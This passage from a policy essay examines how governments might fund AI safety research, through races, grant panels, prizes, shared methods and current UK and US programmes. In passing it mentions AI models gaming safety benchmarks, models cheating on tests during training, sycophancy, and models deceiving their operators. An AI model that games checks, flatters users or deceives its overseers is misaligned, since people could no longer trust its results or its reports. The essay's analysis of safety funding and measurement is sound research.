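The last sign is now very clear in the spending of the largest technology companies. Levin and Maas reasoned in 2020 that investors would spend far more if any research group could make a convincing case that AGI was within reach. By that reasoning, some group has made that case, although investors can be wrong and some of the money is for selling today's AI products.

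Several of the other signs are at least partly present. Progress clearly depends on equipment. Jensen and colleagues cite experiments showing that a neural network's performance tends to improve predictably with more computing. This trend predicts well how the next model will score on a measured task, but it doesn't show what budget would be enough to build AGI. The list of sub-problems is also incomplete. The milestones in Gan's model, automated engineering followed by superhuman research, come from a scenario, and nobody has published an engineering plan comparable to the one Bush gave Roosevelt in 1942.

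The runway idea probably applies to AI capability much better in 2026 than it did in 2020, but that doesn't mean a state could now sprint past everyone. Levin and Maas expected that only a few wealthy governments could afford a sprint, so a government that recognised the runway first would have no rivals. Private companies started first, so a government would be adding money to a sprint already under way. Berg and Ho (2025) estimated in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* that an American national project could bring forward the growth of AI computing by two years. That would have been a substantial lead in July 2025, but the companies have greatly increased their spending since then.

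Safety research is much further from the point where more money reliably brings success. Researchers have not agreed on which problems, if solved, would make a highly capable system safe, and they cannot predict how much safer a system becomes when its developer doubles spending on safety. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development of capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* recounts that the heads of other American AI companies soon supported him, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists asked the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools for such a slowdown. People would have less reason to ask for more time if they thought money could quickly solve the safety problem.

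This imbalance is a serious problem for a crash programme in safe AI. If money reliably speeds up capability research but has unpredictable effects on the pace of safety research, a project under pressure to show results will make faster progress on capability. It could finish first with a system it still doesn't know how to make safe.

### The Human Genome Project and Celera

A publicly funded project once raced a private company to read the human genome, the sequence of about three billion chemical letters in human DNA. From the beginning, scientists knew how to sequence DNA, the goal was clear, and laboratories could divide the chromosomes among themselves.

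The US government led the Human Genome Project, which started in 1990 and was planned to cost about $3 billion over 15 years. The Wellcome Trust, a British charity, paid for much of the work in Britain. Levin and Maas put the actual spending at $400 million a year over 13 years, in 2020 dollars. In May 1998, when the project had sequenced only a few per cent of the genome, the biologist Craig Venter announced that a new company, soon named Celera, would sequence all of it in three years for $200–300 million.

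Celera had a faster method. The public laboratories first mapped large pieces of the genome and then sequenced each one. Celera broke up the whole genome at once, sequenced the fragments on new automated machines, and used computers to put them back in order. The public project responded within months. The Wellcome Trust increased its funding, the American agencies concentrated their money on the largest laboratories, and the project's leaders decided to produce a rough draft first. The public laboratories also bought the new machines, which Celera's parent company sold. On 26 June 2000 the two sides announced their drafts together at the White House. They published the drafts in February 2001. The public project completed its full version in April 2003, two years ahead of the original plan.

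The public project therefore only tied with Celera, despite an eight-year start and a much larger budget. It had spent its early years on maps and methods, and Celera caught up in two years with a better technique. Celera also benefited from the public project's data rules. Since 1996, the project's laboratories had followed the Bermuda Principles, an agreement to put new sequences online within 24 hours. Celera could combine this data with its own, but the public scientists could not do the same with Celera's. An AI project that published its results for the sake of safety would face the same disadvantage.

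Public money did, however, affect who could use the genome. Celera gave academics free access to its data but restricted how they could share it, and it charged companies. These restrictions stopped having an effect on each gene once the public project had sequenced it, at most about two years after the drafts came out. The economist Heidi Williams compared genes that only Celera had sequenced in 2001 with genes already in the public domain, and found that Celera's restrictions reduced later scientific research and product development by about 20% to 30%. The public project prevented this reduction for most of the genome and limited how long it lasted for the rest.

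Williams's result is good evidence that a short private lead can have lasting effects, and that public funding can limit those effects even if the public project doesn't clearly win. The result only partly applies to AI. A second copy of the genome was valuable because it ended Celera's control of the first. If the danger is that someone builds an AI system nobody can control, a safe system that arrives a year later may not help. Celera was also small compared with the public project, whereas the leading AI developers have more money than any public project is likely to get.

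### What would have to be true

Funding could decide which AI project succeeds first if most of the following conditions held.

1. **The careful project's budget is comparable to what its rivals spend on frontier research.** This does not hold for any new public project on the scale governments have so far considered normal for science. It might hold at Manhattan Project scale if the companies' spending on the race is only a fraction of their total investment.

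2. **The project can quickly turn money into computing and staff.** Computing capacity is scarce at present, so it would have trouble doing so unless the government used legal powers to get priority, which would also slow its rivals.

3. **The project is already close to the front.** A new state laboratory would not be. One of today's leading developers would, if the government were willing to back a company.

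4. **More money brings the finish closer.** This is probably true of capability now. There is little reason to think it is true of safety, so a government could choose the winner and still not get a safe system.

5. **Rivals do not cancel out the subsidy.** They could do so by spending more, by copying what the subsidised project learns, or by taking fewer precautions. Nothing prevents any of these today.

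6. **The subsidy is large enough to produce a comfortable lead.** A small one may only make the race closer. Governments can easily afford the small kind and would struggle to afford the large.

The conditions are most nearly met when two or three developers are almost level, one of them is much more careful than the others, and the government backs that one heavily. A fall in private investment would also help. A government that started its own laboratory from nothing in late 2026 would fail the third condition and probably the first two. Its success would depend on the companies being much further from AGI than their spending implies.

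## Should the money go to the safest researchers or to methods everyone can use?

A government can spend its AI safety money on the developers it judges trustworthy or on methods that any developer could use. Most of the money should probably go to methods. Governments are not good at judging how people will behave years later, and because only a handful of developers are near the front of the field, one wrong choice could waste the whole budget. But funding methods also has a serious drawback, because research meant to make AI safer often makes it more capable.

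### Picking careful people

A funder can read a developer's proposal, check its record and interview its staff, but it most needs to know what the developer will do when its system is almost finished and a rival is a few weeks behind. Nobody can observe that in advance, and the developer may not know either.

In 2017 Open Philanthropy, an American foundation worried about AI risk, gave $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a small non-profit. The foundation's head joined OpenAI's board, which gave the funder unusually good access. In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit company and accepted a $1 billion investment from Microsoft. In 2021 several of its former senior staff founded a competitor, Anthropic. The grant is defensible, since OpenAI did important safety research in those years. But a funder who chose OpenAI for its legal structure and its people would have lost much of both within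 four years.

Applicants also learn what panels reward, so if a government pays for carefulness, careless developers will describe themselves as careful, which is easy to do. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) warn that researchers have an incentive to present capability work as safety work when they apply for grants. They add that work by well-known safety researchers often passes as safety research because of who wrote it. A funder should therefore give more weight to evidence that is hard to fake, such as a developer having delayed a profitable release.

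A government that wanted to fund "ethical" researchers would have to define the word, and governments disagree about what it means. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require it to uphold "core socialist values". In July 2025 President Donald Trump ordered US agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The European Union's AI Act puts more emphasis on fundamental rights. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the US military. Some people would consider those employees ideal candidates for a safety grant, while the Pentagon might consider them unreliable. An election halfway through a grant could also change the definition. Methods are easier to agree on, because governments with very different ethics could all want to know whether a model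 is deceiving its operators.

### How well do expert panels choose?

McGinnis wanted panels like those of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to choose AI projects, so studies of NIH panels give some idea of how well his would work. According to *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, three reviewers assess each application in depth and give it preliminary scores. The panel then meets and usually discusses only the better-scoring half. Every eligible member then scores those applications.

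Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, replicated this process with 43 reviewers and a common set of 25 applications. The reviewers did not agree on which applications were better, and the result seemed to depend more on who reviewed an application than on what it proposed. Hamilton (2018), in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, quotes one of the researchers as saying that each reviewer was consistent. Reviewers differed from one another in how they turned a given number of weaknesses into a score.

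Discussion brought reviewers on the same panel closer to agreement, but it didn't make different panels agree. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect, 0 is chance, and 0.8 counts as reliable. Agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08 before their panels met. Afterwards, agreement within each panel rose to 0.67, but agreement between panels that had considered the same applications was −0.05.

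The NIH had eventually funded all 25 of these applications, so they were all fairly strong, and reviewers find it harder to agree on how to rank similar applications. But 412 scientists who each reviewed three NIH proposals from a set of 48, half of which the agency had turned down, also agreed very little about merit.

Other funders do somewhat better. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications to four Norwegian funders. Average reliability, measured as the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications, was 0.50 to 0.65, below the usual standard of 0.75 for good reliability. Reviewers whose scoring was consistently unusual accounted for only about 3% of the disagreement, so replacing them would hardly help. Reviewers chosen for their expertise in the subject disagreed slightly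 more than ordinary panel members.

Adding reviewers does help. If a single reviewer's reliability is r, the reliability of the average of k reviewers is

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Hesselberg and colleagues cite a Norwegian funder where r, the reliability of a single reviewer, was 0.29. Three reviewers together would reach a reliability of 0.55, and it would take eight to pass 0.75. Funders also need more than reliability, since eight reviewers can agree and all be wrong.

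Panel scores do predict results to some extent. Among 137,215 NIH grants funded between 1980 and 2008, a score one standard deviation worse was associated with about 15% fewer later citations and 7% fewer publications, even between applicants with similar records, experience and institutions. It was also associated with 14% fewer patents that built on the work. This is compatible with what Pier and colleagues found, because a weak relationship that is clear across 137,000 grants may not be detectable in 25. The relationship is weak compared with how much the results varied. The median grant led to 116 citations, but a few led to so many more that the average was 291.

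Citations are also a doubtful measure for AI safety, because a paper could attract thousands of them by making models more useful. Panels may pass over the best new ideas. *Choose Your Moments* (Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader, 2023) points out that agencies usually average reviewers' scores, which works against novel proposals because reviewers are less likely to agree on them.

An agency that makes a hundred small grants can tolerate all this, because the few successes may make up for the failures. Some funders, such as the British Academy, use a lottery to choose among applications that reviewers consider good enough. Using a lottery to award a $100 billion subsidy would be reckless, but a panel choosing among four or five leading AI developers may not do much better, and it gets only one try.

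### Holding developers to their promises

If a government cannot predict how a developer will behave, it can try to influence that behavior through the terms of the funding. The simplest way is to pay in stages, as the US Department of Energy does for small companies. The economist Sabrina Howell compared firms that narrowly won the department's first-stage grants of about $150,000 with firms that narrowly missed them. Winning roughly doubled a firm's chance of later attracting venture capital, from 10% to 19%. The much larger second-stage grants had no clear effect on that chance.

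Small early payments may therefore be excellent value for a funder looking for promising young teams. They are less useful for controlling a leading AI developer, which is most dangerous late in development, when it needs the government's money least. The government could withhold its largest payment until independent testers had examined the finished system, but even that might not deter a company that expected to earn far more from the system.

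Audit rights would let officials check whether a developer was keeping its promises. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superhuman AI. It disbanded the team less than a year later, and Fortune reported that the team had never received anything close to that share. An auditor with access to the company's computing records could have discovered the shortfall within months. But auditors can count processors and hours much more easily than they can judge whether the research is any good, so a developer could meet its quota with work that achieves nothing.

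A binding commitment goes further because the government can enforce it. For example, a developer might have to repay its grant, or license its technology to others, if it released a system that had failed an agreed test. But the government must also be willing to use its powers. Since 1980, US law has allowed agencies, under certain conditions, to force the licensing of inventions they funded. Over the next four decades, agencies received several petitions to do so, mostly about expensive medicines, and never agreed to one. A government might be even more reluctant to penalise its country's leading AI company during a race.

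Prizes avoid the question of character because anyone who meets the goal gets paid. In 2004 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, offered $1 million for a driverless vehicle that could cross the Mojave Desert, but no vehicle got further than about seven miles. The next year DARPA doubled the prize, and five vehicles finished a 132-mile course. Everyone could see whether a vehicle had finished. IFP, an American think tank, has proposed prizes for verification technology, meaning tools that let one party check what another is doing with its AI hardware. Prizes seem to suit this technology because judges could test each device by hiring people to try to fool it.

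A prize for the safest model would be much harder to judge. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined four tests of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks using software tools. One of the tests, R-Judge, shows a model records of what agents did and asks whether each was unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. A program that answers "unsafe" every time catches all of them, and 52.7% of its warnings are correct because that is the share of unsafe records in the test. Its score is therefore

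F1 = 2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527) = 0.69

Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower than this, although all five distinguished safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

The choice of test could also decide who won. Of the 18 models that Wang and colleagues compared on three of the tests, Llama-3.1-8B came first on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task a model completes, but last at recognising harmless records in R-Judge. AgentHarm's score does not distinguish refusing a task from trying and failing, so a weak model can look safe. If a government offered a large prize for any of these scores, it would soon get models that scored well but might learn little about whether they were safe.

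### Why companies spend too little on shared methods

A published safety method is what economists call a public good. One developer can use it without leaving less for the others, and it is hard to stop rivals from copying it. Suppose a method would cost $100 million to develop and would save each of four developers $40 million in accidents and lawsuits. Together they would save $160 million, but no company would pay for it alone, and each would rather wait for another to develop it. The public would benefit too, perhaps far more than the companies, but that benefit would not add to any company's profits.

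A company could pay for the method and keep it secret, but then the method would protect only that company's customers. The company might have a reason for secrecy if safer products helped it win business from its rivals.

Companies do pay for some shared safety research, partly because publishing it helps them recruit. They may also fear that a rival's accident would hurt them. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, American utilities set up an institute to inspect one another's plants and share safety lessons, because another accident anywhere could have threatened the whole industry. AI companies might reach the same conclusion. But the utilities mostly served separate regions and were not competing with one another, so they had less to lose by sharing.

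### A shared method compared with a subsidy

An example shows how much difference a shared method could make. Suppose four developers are equally likely to finish first. One is careful, and its system would cause a disaster with probability 10%. For each of the others, the probability is 40%. If only the first system matters, the overall risk is

0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 40% = 32.5%

A government could subsidise the careful developer enough to raise its chance of finishing first from 25% to 36%, which cost $125 billion under the more favourable assumption in the earlier illustration of what a budget buys. Or the government could pay for a method that halves every developer's risk. The last column of the table assumes that all four developers finish their systems and that each could independently cause a disaster.

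| Policy | Risk if only the first system matters | Risk if all four systems matter |
|---|---|---|
| No spending | 32.5% | 80.6% |
| Subsidy for the careful developer | 29.2% | 80.6% |
| Shared method, used by all four | 16.3% | 51.4% |
| Shared method, used only by the careful developer | 31.3% | 79.5% |

Even if only the first system mattered, the subsidy would have to raise the careful developer's chance of winning to about 79% to do as well as the shared method. On the same assumption, a method that cut everyone's risk by just over a tenth would match the $125 billion subsidy. If later systems are dangerous too, the subsidy would not reduce the risk, because it changes the order in which developers finish without changing what they build.

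The numbers are invented, and a research programme might well fail to halve everyone's risk. The result also depends heavily on adoption, as the last row of the table shows. Careless developers will use a method if it is cheap and easy, so a government should pay for the dull work of turning a research result into reliable software that fits into existing training. It might also have to pay developers to use the software. Some developers will respond by taking more risks elsewhere. If every developer lost half of its safety gain by moving faster, the risk from the first system would be about 24%, still well below the risk under the subsidy.

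### When safety research speeds up capability

The main objection to funding methods everyone can use is that they may bring dangerous AI closer. People who worry about this want differential technological development, in which protective technologies advance faster than dangerous ones. Sotala and Yampolskiy wanted something similar for research.

Suppose researchers need five years to learn how to make AGI safe, but developers will build it in four. A project that brings the safety work forward by six months and AGI forward by two reduces the gap from 12 months to eight. If it brings both forward by six months, the gap stays the same and everyone has less time to prepare. If it brings AGI forward by nine months, the gap grows to 15 months, even though the project produced real safety research. Funders will usually have to guess these numbers when they decide whether to support a project.

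The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, led by Paul Christiano, published an influential version in 2017, hoping to teach machines goals that are hard to write down. In one experiment, a simulated robot learned to backflip from about 900 human choices between pairs of short video clips.

For a language model, people compare pairs of answers and say which they prefer. Researchers use these choices to train a second model, called a reward model, which gives each answer a score r. They adjust it so that its scores predict people's choices as well as possible, using the formula

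probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its original behaviour.

In 2022 OpenAI used this method to make a version of GPT-3 called InstructGPT. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The method also made the model's answers more truthful and somewhat less toxic. The extra training for the largest version took less than 2% of the computing that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3. Because the method improved models with so little extra computing, nearly every developer adopted it.

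In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which was trained with much the same method and reached an estimated 100 million users within about two months. The huge investment that followed paid for more powerful models. Christiano has defended the research. He argues that the method was so simple that companies would have adopted something like it anyway, and that it prepared researchers to study harder alignment problems. He may be right about the timing, but the episode is still a warning for funders, because the main spillover was commercial. Human feedback turned models into products that people wanted, and a panel looking only at the technical proposal could easily have failed to foresee this.

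### Testing whether safety scores track capability

Ren and colleagues wanted to use measurements, rather than arguments, to decide which research counts as safety. They gave dozens of language models a set of ordinary capability tests, including mathematics, medical questions and common-sense reasoning. They then combined each model's results into a single capability score, weighted to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. For the chat models, this score accounted for about 71% of the variation. They also ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and calculated how closely the two rankings matched. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other.

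| Safety test | What a higher score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Better recognition of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Fewer common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Answers closer to what people prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | More correct answers to expert science questions | 77.7% |
| Calibration error on MMLU | Confidence that better matches accuracy | 20.1% |
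| Human-written jailbreaks | Better resistance to prompts meant to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Less repeating of the user's own opinion | −66.8% |
| Biosecurity questions | Less knowledge that could help build a weapon | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Several of the safety tests therefore measured much the same thing as an ordinary capability test, and Ren and colleagues concluded that this was true of around half of those they examined. A company could raise its scores on those tests by training a larger model, then advertise the result as progress on safety.

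Governments can use this to decide what to fund, though Ren and colleagues do not emphasise that use. If a problem shrinks as models become more capable, companies will largely solve it anyway, and public money will add little. Sycophancy gets worse with capability, and companies may not be eager to fix it because many users enjoy being agreed with, so a grant for work on it is more likely to pay for something new. The negative correlation on the biosecurity questions is unsurprising because more capable models know more, but companies have mixed incentives there too.

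The correlations compare different models, so they do not show whether applying a particular safety method to one model also makes it more capable, which is what a funder wants to know. A technique might make a model much more truthful without improving it at anything else, even though truthfulness and capability usually rise together across models. Ren and colleagues accept that researchers can control for this by keeping the model constant, but they think such norms are weak and that people soon ignore them. A funder can enforce this control by requiring grantees to test the same model on safety and capability before and after applying their method.

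Later studies suggest that safety tests can't simply be divided into good and bad. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) reports results from 53 models on 56 tests. Safety tests meant to measure the same thing often ranked models differently. Rankings on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability rankings than with one another, though more capable models did worse on privacy and unsafe behaviour.

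One example is BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes. A typical question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks which of them is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. BBQ's accuracy score correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. Companies releasing a new model often report BBQ accuracy as their only measure of bias.

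Desai and colleagues also found that the format of a test could matter more than its subject. Tests that used another AI model to grade free-form answers tended to agree with one another, whatever they were meant to measure. A funder should therefore see a method work on several kinds of test before concluding that it improves safety in general.

Studies of AI agents give mixed results on whether more capable models are safer. *LPS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer through long tasks, found that more capable models were generally safer, especially the proprietary ones. *PropensityBench* (2025) measures how readily agents behave dangerously, for example in cybersecurity, and found only a weak relationship with general capability. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the most capable models it tested, was among the worst. Wang and colleagues found that the relationship could depend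 on how researchers scored a single test. On R-Judge, models that did better on two knowledge tests tended to have higher F1 scores but were barely better at recognising harmless records.

### Does public money replace private money?

Even a well-chosen grant achieves nothing if a company would have paid for the same work. This happens fairly often in other fields. In 2000 the economists Paul David, Bronwyn Hall and Andrew Toole reviewed 33 earlier sets of results, and about a third showed public research money replacing private money. Newer evidence is more encouraging. Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen used changes in defence spending to study research in several rich countries, and found that when a government increased its research funding for an industry by 10%, companies in that industry increased their own by 5% to 6%.

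If public money for AI safety leads companies to spend more on their own research in general, much of the extra could go to capability, so the increase would be less welcome than in most fields. A government would rather see companies match its spending on safety, which it could require as a condition of funding.

Public money can also raise researchers' pay without producing much more research. Training a scientist takes years, so a sudden increase in government spending goes partly to higher salaries for existing scientists. Austan Goolsbee, an economist at the University of Chicago, found this effect in American data and estimated that studies ignoring it could overstate the benefits of government research spending by 30% to 50%. The effect may be worse in AI safety, where few people have experience with the most capable models and most of them already work for the companies. A government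 that hired a company's safety team would mostly be moving existing work out of the company, and the work might be harder to do in government. It would get more for its money by training new researchers or attracting people from capability research and from fields such as mathematics and computer security.

### How much is safety worth?

The right way to spend the money also depends on how much there is. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Stanford economist Jones (2025) considers how much to spend by asking what people would pay to avoid being killed by AI. Jones includes disasters caused by people misusing AI and by AI itself.

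American policymakers value a life at around $10 million when they decide, for example, whether a safety rule is worth its cost. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual output per person. If the risk is spread over 20 years, this comes to $5,000 per person per year, or roughly 5% of GDP. Jones compares this with Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP to address a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

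His figure of 5% is a rough calculation that depends on three large assumptions:

- AI has at least a 1% chance of killing everyone within 20 years, for which Jones relies on expert opinion.
- People value avoiding a shared catastrophe as they value avoiding the small individual risks from which economists derive the $10 million.
- The spending works. If it removed only a fifth of the risk, it would be worth about 1% of GDP.

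Jones also built a fuller model in which the effectiveness of spending varies. He reports that most of the combinations he tried justified spending at least 1% of GDP a year. He counts only people alive today, so this result does not depend on caring about future generations. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, likewise argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough to justify much more government spending on catastrophic risks.

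One percent of US GDP is now more than $300 billion a year. The case for governments spending far more than they do today is strong even if Jones's estimate is ten times too high. But his model estimates what a reduction in risk is worth, and nobody has measured how much reduction a dollar of safety research buys. Ten thousand researchers at $1 million each, including equipment, would cost $10 billion a year, and there are probably not ten thousand people ready to do the work, so most of a budget on Jones's scale would have to go to something other than salaries.

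Computing power is the obvious candidate, and AI systems that do research may soon make it more useful. IFP describes an experiment in which Anthropic's models and two human researchers spent about the same time, five to seven days, on an open problem in AI safety. The models achieved a 97% improvement and the humans 23%. The experiment covered only one problem, and Anthropic was testing its own product. If the result holds more widely, a government could buy safety research without waiting years to train people. It would have to control how researchers used the computing power, because the same systems could work on making AI more capable instead.

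## What have governments funded so far to make AI safer?

Jones's estimate could justify US spending of $300 billion a year, which is thousands of times larger than the budgets of the main public programmes for AI safety research. The oldest grants from these programmes are only a few years old. One programme has already dropped a large part of its original plan, and another has cancelled its second round.

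### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with just over £15 million. By February 2026, new partners had added £12 million and the UK government had announced the first grants, to 60 projects in eight countries. Unlike the grants McGinnis proposed, the project's grants do not require researchers to make AI more capable.

The UK AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 after judging each one on relevance, feasibility, innovation, the team's ability, and whether anyone could act on the results. Institute staff helped these applicants improve their plans and budgets before expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals.

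About one applicant in 13 got a grant, but three in five of those shortlisted did, so the first cut mattered most. UK AISI's *How to apply* set the deadline for 10 September 2025 and the first-stage results for 17 September. If the institute kept to that timetable, it rejected nearly nine-tenths of the applications within a week of the deadline, though some had presumably arrived earlier. Given how much expert reviewers disagree, the first cut probably rejected some good proposals, but it also saved about 700 teams from writing a full application that would most likely have failed.

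The average grant was about £450,000, enough to pay a few researchers for a year or two but not to train a large model. Many of the projects are theoretical, in fields such as mathematics, economics and cognitive science. For example, the economists Dirk Bergemann at Yale and Stephen Morris at MIT are applying mechanism design, the study of how to write rules so that self-interested participants produce a good result. They are modelling how an AI system's behaviour adapts to its users' preferences over time. They are also studying what an AI system should remember, since a developer can make it forget things in a way an employer can't with a person. Any developer could use this shared research.

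Governments provided only part of the £27 million. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth, so governments paid at most £21.4 million. They almost certainly paid less, because the other backers include Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and several philanthropic funds, as well as public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia. The institute's announcement does not list these backers' contributions separately.

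In February the UK AI Security Institute promised a second round of grants for the summer. By mid-August it had closed applications and announced that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason, but one possible explanation is that it was losing the people who ran the project. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and at least two others from its alignment team left during 2026 to found a non-profit called Resolution. The cancellation is a setback for the hundreds of applicants who missed out in the first round, and it makes it harder for a university to hire someone on the expectation of another grant.

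The institute also runs a smaller Challenge Fund, which offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project. It normally pays monthly in arrears, after researchers have reported on agreed milestones. This protects the taxpayer, but a small non-profit may not be able to pay salaries while it waits. According to UK AISI's *Grants*, applicants should propose research that would not happen without the money. This is a sensible way to avoid displacing other funding, but it is hard to enforce because every applicant has a reason to say their project qualifies. Another of the institute's schemes has given 20 projects up to £200,000 each to protect infrastructure and services, such as energy grids and hospitals, from AI failures.

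### Does company money affect which projects get funded?

OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* states that the company's $7.5 million grant (about £5.6 million) does not "influence the existing process" for choosing projects, and only allows the institute to fund more of those that experts had already vetted. Renaissance Philanthropy helps to administer the grant.

This is plausible because applications had closed about five months before OpenAI joined, so OpenAI could not have shaped what researchers proposed. At the average grant size, OpenAI's money would pay for about 12 projects. If the institute funded proposals in order of merit, these were the ones that would otherwise have narrowly missed funding.

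Anthropic and Amazon Web Services cannot make the same defence, because they were backers from the start. There is no evidence that either interfered, but applicants knew who was paying when they wrote their proposals. Someone planning to show that a sponsor's safety method does not work might have hesitated.

OpenAI's influence could also grow with time. A fund that gets a fifth of its money from one company has a reason not to upset that company before the next funding round. The institute also relies on developers for early access to their models, which it tests before release. It would find it much more awkward to publish a damaging result about a company that was also paying for its grants.

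OpenAI argues that companies are best placed to do research that needs frontier models and a lot of computing, and that independent researchers should explore theory and ideas that fit no company's plans. There is a good case for this division of labour, but it also suits OpenAI, because theorists do not need access to its models and are unlikely to find faults in its products. OpenAI cannot have caused the Alignment Project's interest in theory, since the institute had chosen its topics before OpenAI contributed. If a future programme moved further toward theory after taking company money, that would deserve more suspicion.

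Governments can reduce the problem without refusing the money. They could ask companies to commit funding for several years, so that none can withdraw after an unwelcome result. They could also publish how much each company gives. Taking money from rival companies also helps, because OpenAI would not want Anthropic to control the fund. This helps less with research that all the companies would dislike, such as evidence that they should slow down.

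### Safeguarded AI changes course

Safeguarded AI is Britain's largest programme in this area. It has £59 million from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds risky research and gives its programme directors unusual freedom. Under the programme's original plan, an AI system would supply a mathematical proof with each design or decision, and a "gatekeeper" would check the proof and block anything that did not meet a stated safety rule. A small, simple program can check a proof produced by a very complicated one, so people would not have to trust the AI.

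The plan needed AI that was good at writing such proofs. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency intended to give £18 million, nearly a third of the budget, to one non-profit to develop this AI. It first paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals, but cancelled the competition in November 2025, shortly before the deadline.

David Dalrymple, who directed the programme, explains the decision in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Each new frontier model over the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and he now thought companies would soon produce many of the abilities the programme needed on their own. He told colleagues he would probably choose none of the teams. They stopped after the agency's technology chief asked why they should continue.

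This is a good example of a government avoiding crowding out. ARIA could easily have spent the £18 million and reported a success, since the winning team would probably have built something that worked. But companies were already about to supply most of what the money would have bought. The decision did have drawbacks. Teams that had spent months on their proposals lost the chance to compete, and a funder that often did this would find it harder to attract applicants.

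ARIA moved the £18 million into tools for writing and checking proofs. Nora Ammann, who replaced Dalrymple as director in 2026, gives a second reason for the change. The programme had hoped to persuade governments that powerful AI should operate only behind a gatekeeper, but she writes in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on this has become less likely, and that the programme will concentrate on making society more resilient.

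In practice, this means cybersecurity at first. ARIA wants teams to use AI to write important software, such as the programs that protect a power grid's internet connections, along with proofs that the software has the necessary security properties. The teams will work in eight-week cycles while a separate team tries to break what they build. By early December 2026, ARIA had not announced the winners of its first cybersecurity competition. The programme is due to end in late 2027, which leaves the winners about a year.

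This work could be very useful if AI makes cyberattacks easier, but it is further from the original aim. Secure software limits the damage a dangerous AI system can do without making the system more likely to do what its developers intend.

The new plan may also speed up capability research. ARIA will give the tools away, and Dalrymple expects AI companies to use them in training. A model that has to prove its program works in every possible case cannot cheat as easily as one that only has to pass a few tests. He calls training with the tools a "win-win", because models that are better at proofs would make the tools more useful. But those models would probably also be better at mathematics and programming in general, which companies want for their own reasons.

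### American research programmes

The US Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, had already shown that mathematical proof can protect real machines. Between 2012 and 2017 its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme rebuilt the software of several vehicles, including an unmanned helicopter. The helicopter ran on a small operating-system core that researchers had proved correct. DARPA then gave professional hackers control of one part of the onboard computer, and they could not get from there to the flight controls. Dalrymple cited this result in support of his own programme. At the time, Kathleen Fisher, who had led the DARPA work, was about to become ARIA's chief executive.

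It is one of the clearest successes of publicly funded research in this area, but it depended on engineers writing down exactly what the software should do. Nobody can yet do that for a large language model, which learns its behaviour from training.

DARPA has since funded research on AI itself. A programme that began in 2019 worked on inputs designed to fool AI systems, such as subtly altered images, and produced free software for testing defences. From 2023 to 2025, DARPA also ran a competition for AI systems that find and repair software flaws, with nearly $30 million in prizes. As in the driverless-vehicle race, the judges could tell who had succeeded. In the final, the competing systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and 18 real ones.

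The National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of America's university research, ran a grant programme aimed more directly at AI safety, called *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*. NSF asked researchers to go beyond making AI accurate or efficient, by building systems that would cope with extreme events and finding ways to detect when a system was behaving unsafely. Cooper (2024) reports that 11 projects shared $10.9 million, or about $1 million each.

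The foundation Open Philanthropy, which had earlier funded OpenAI, gave the NSF $5 million to pass on to researchers. If all of it went to those 11 projects, the foundation paid for nearly half of the government's grants. It may also have persuaded the government to start the programme, whereas governments often hope that public money will attract private donors. The NSF has since archived the programme and no longer invites proposals under it.

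### The American testing centre

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the American counterpart of the UK AI Security Institute. It mainly tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, but it also does some research. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department.

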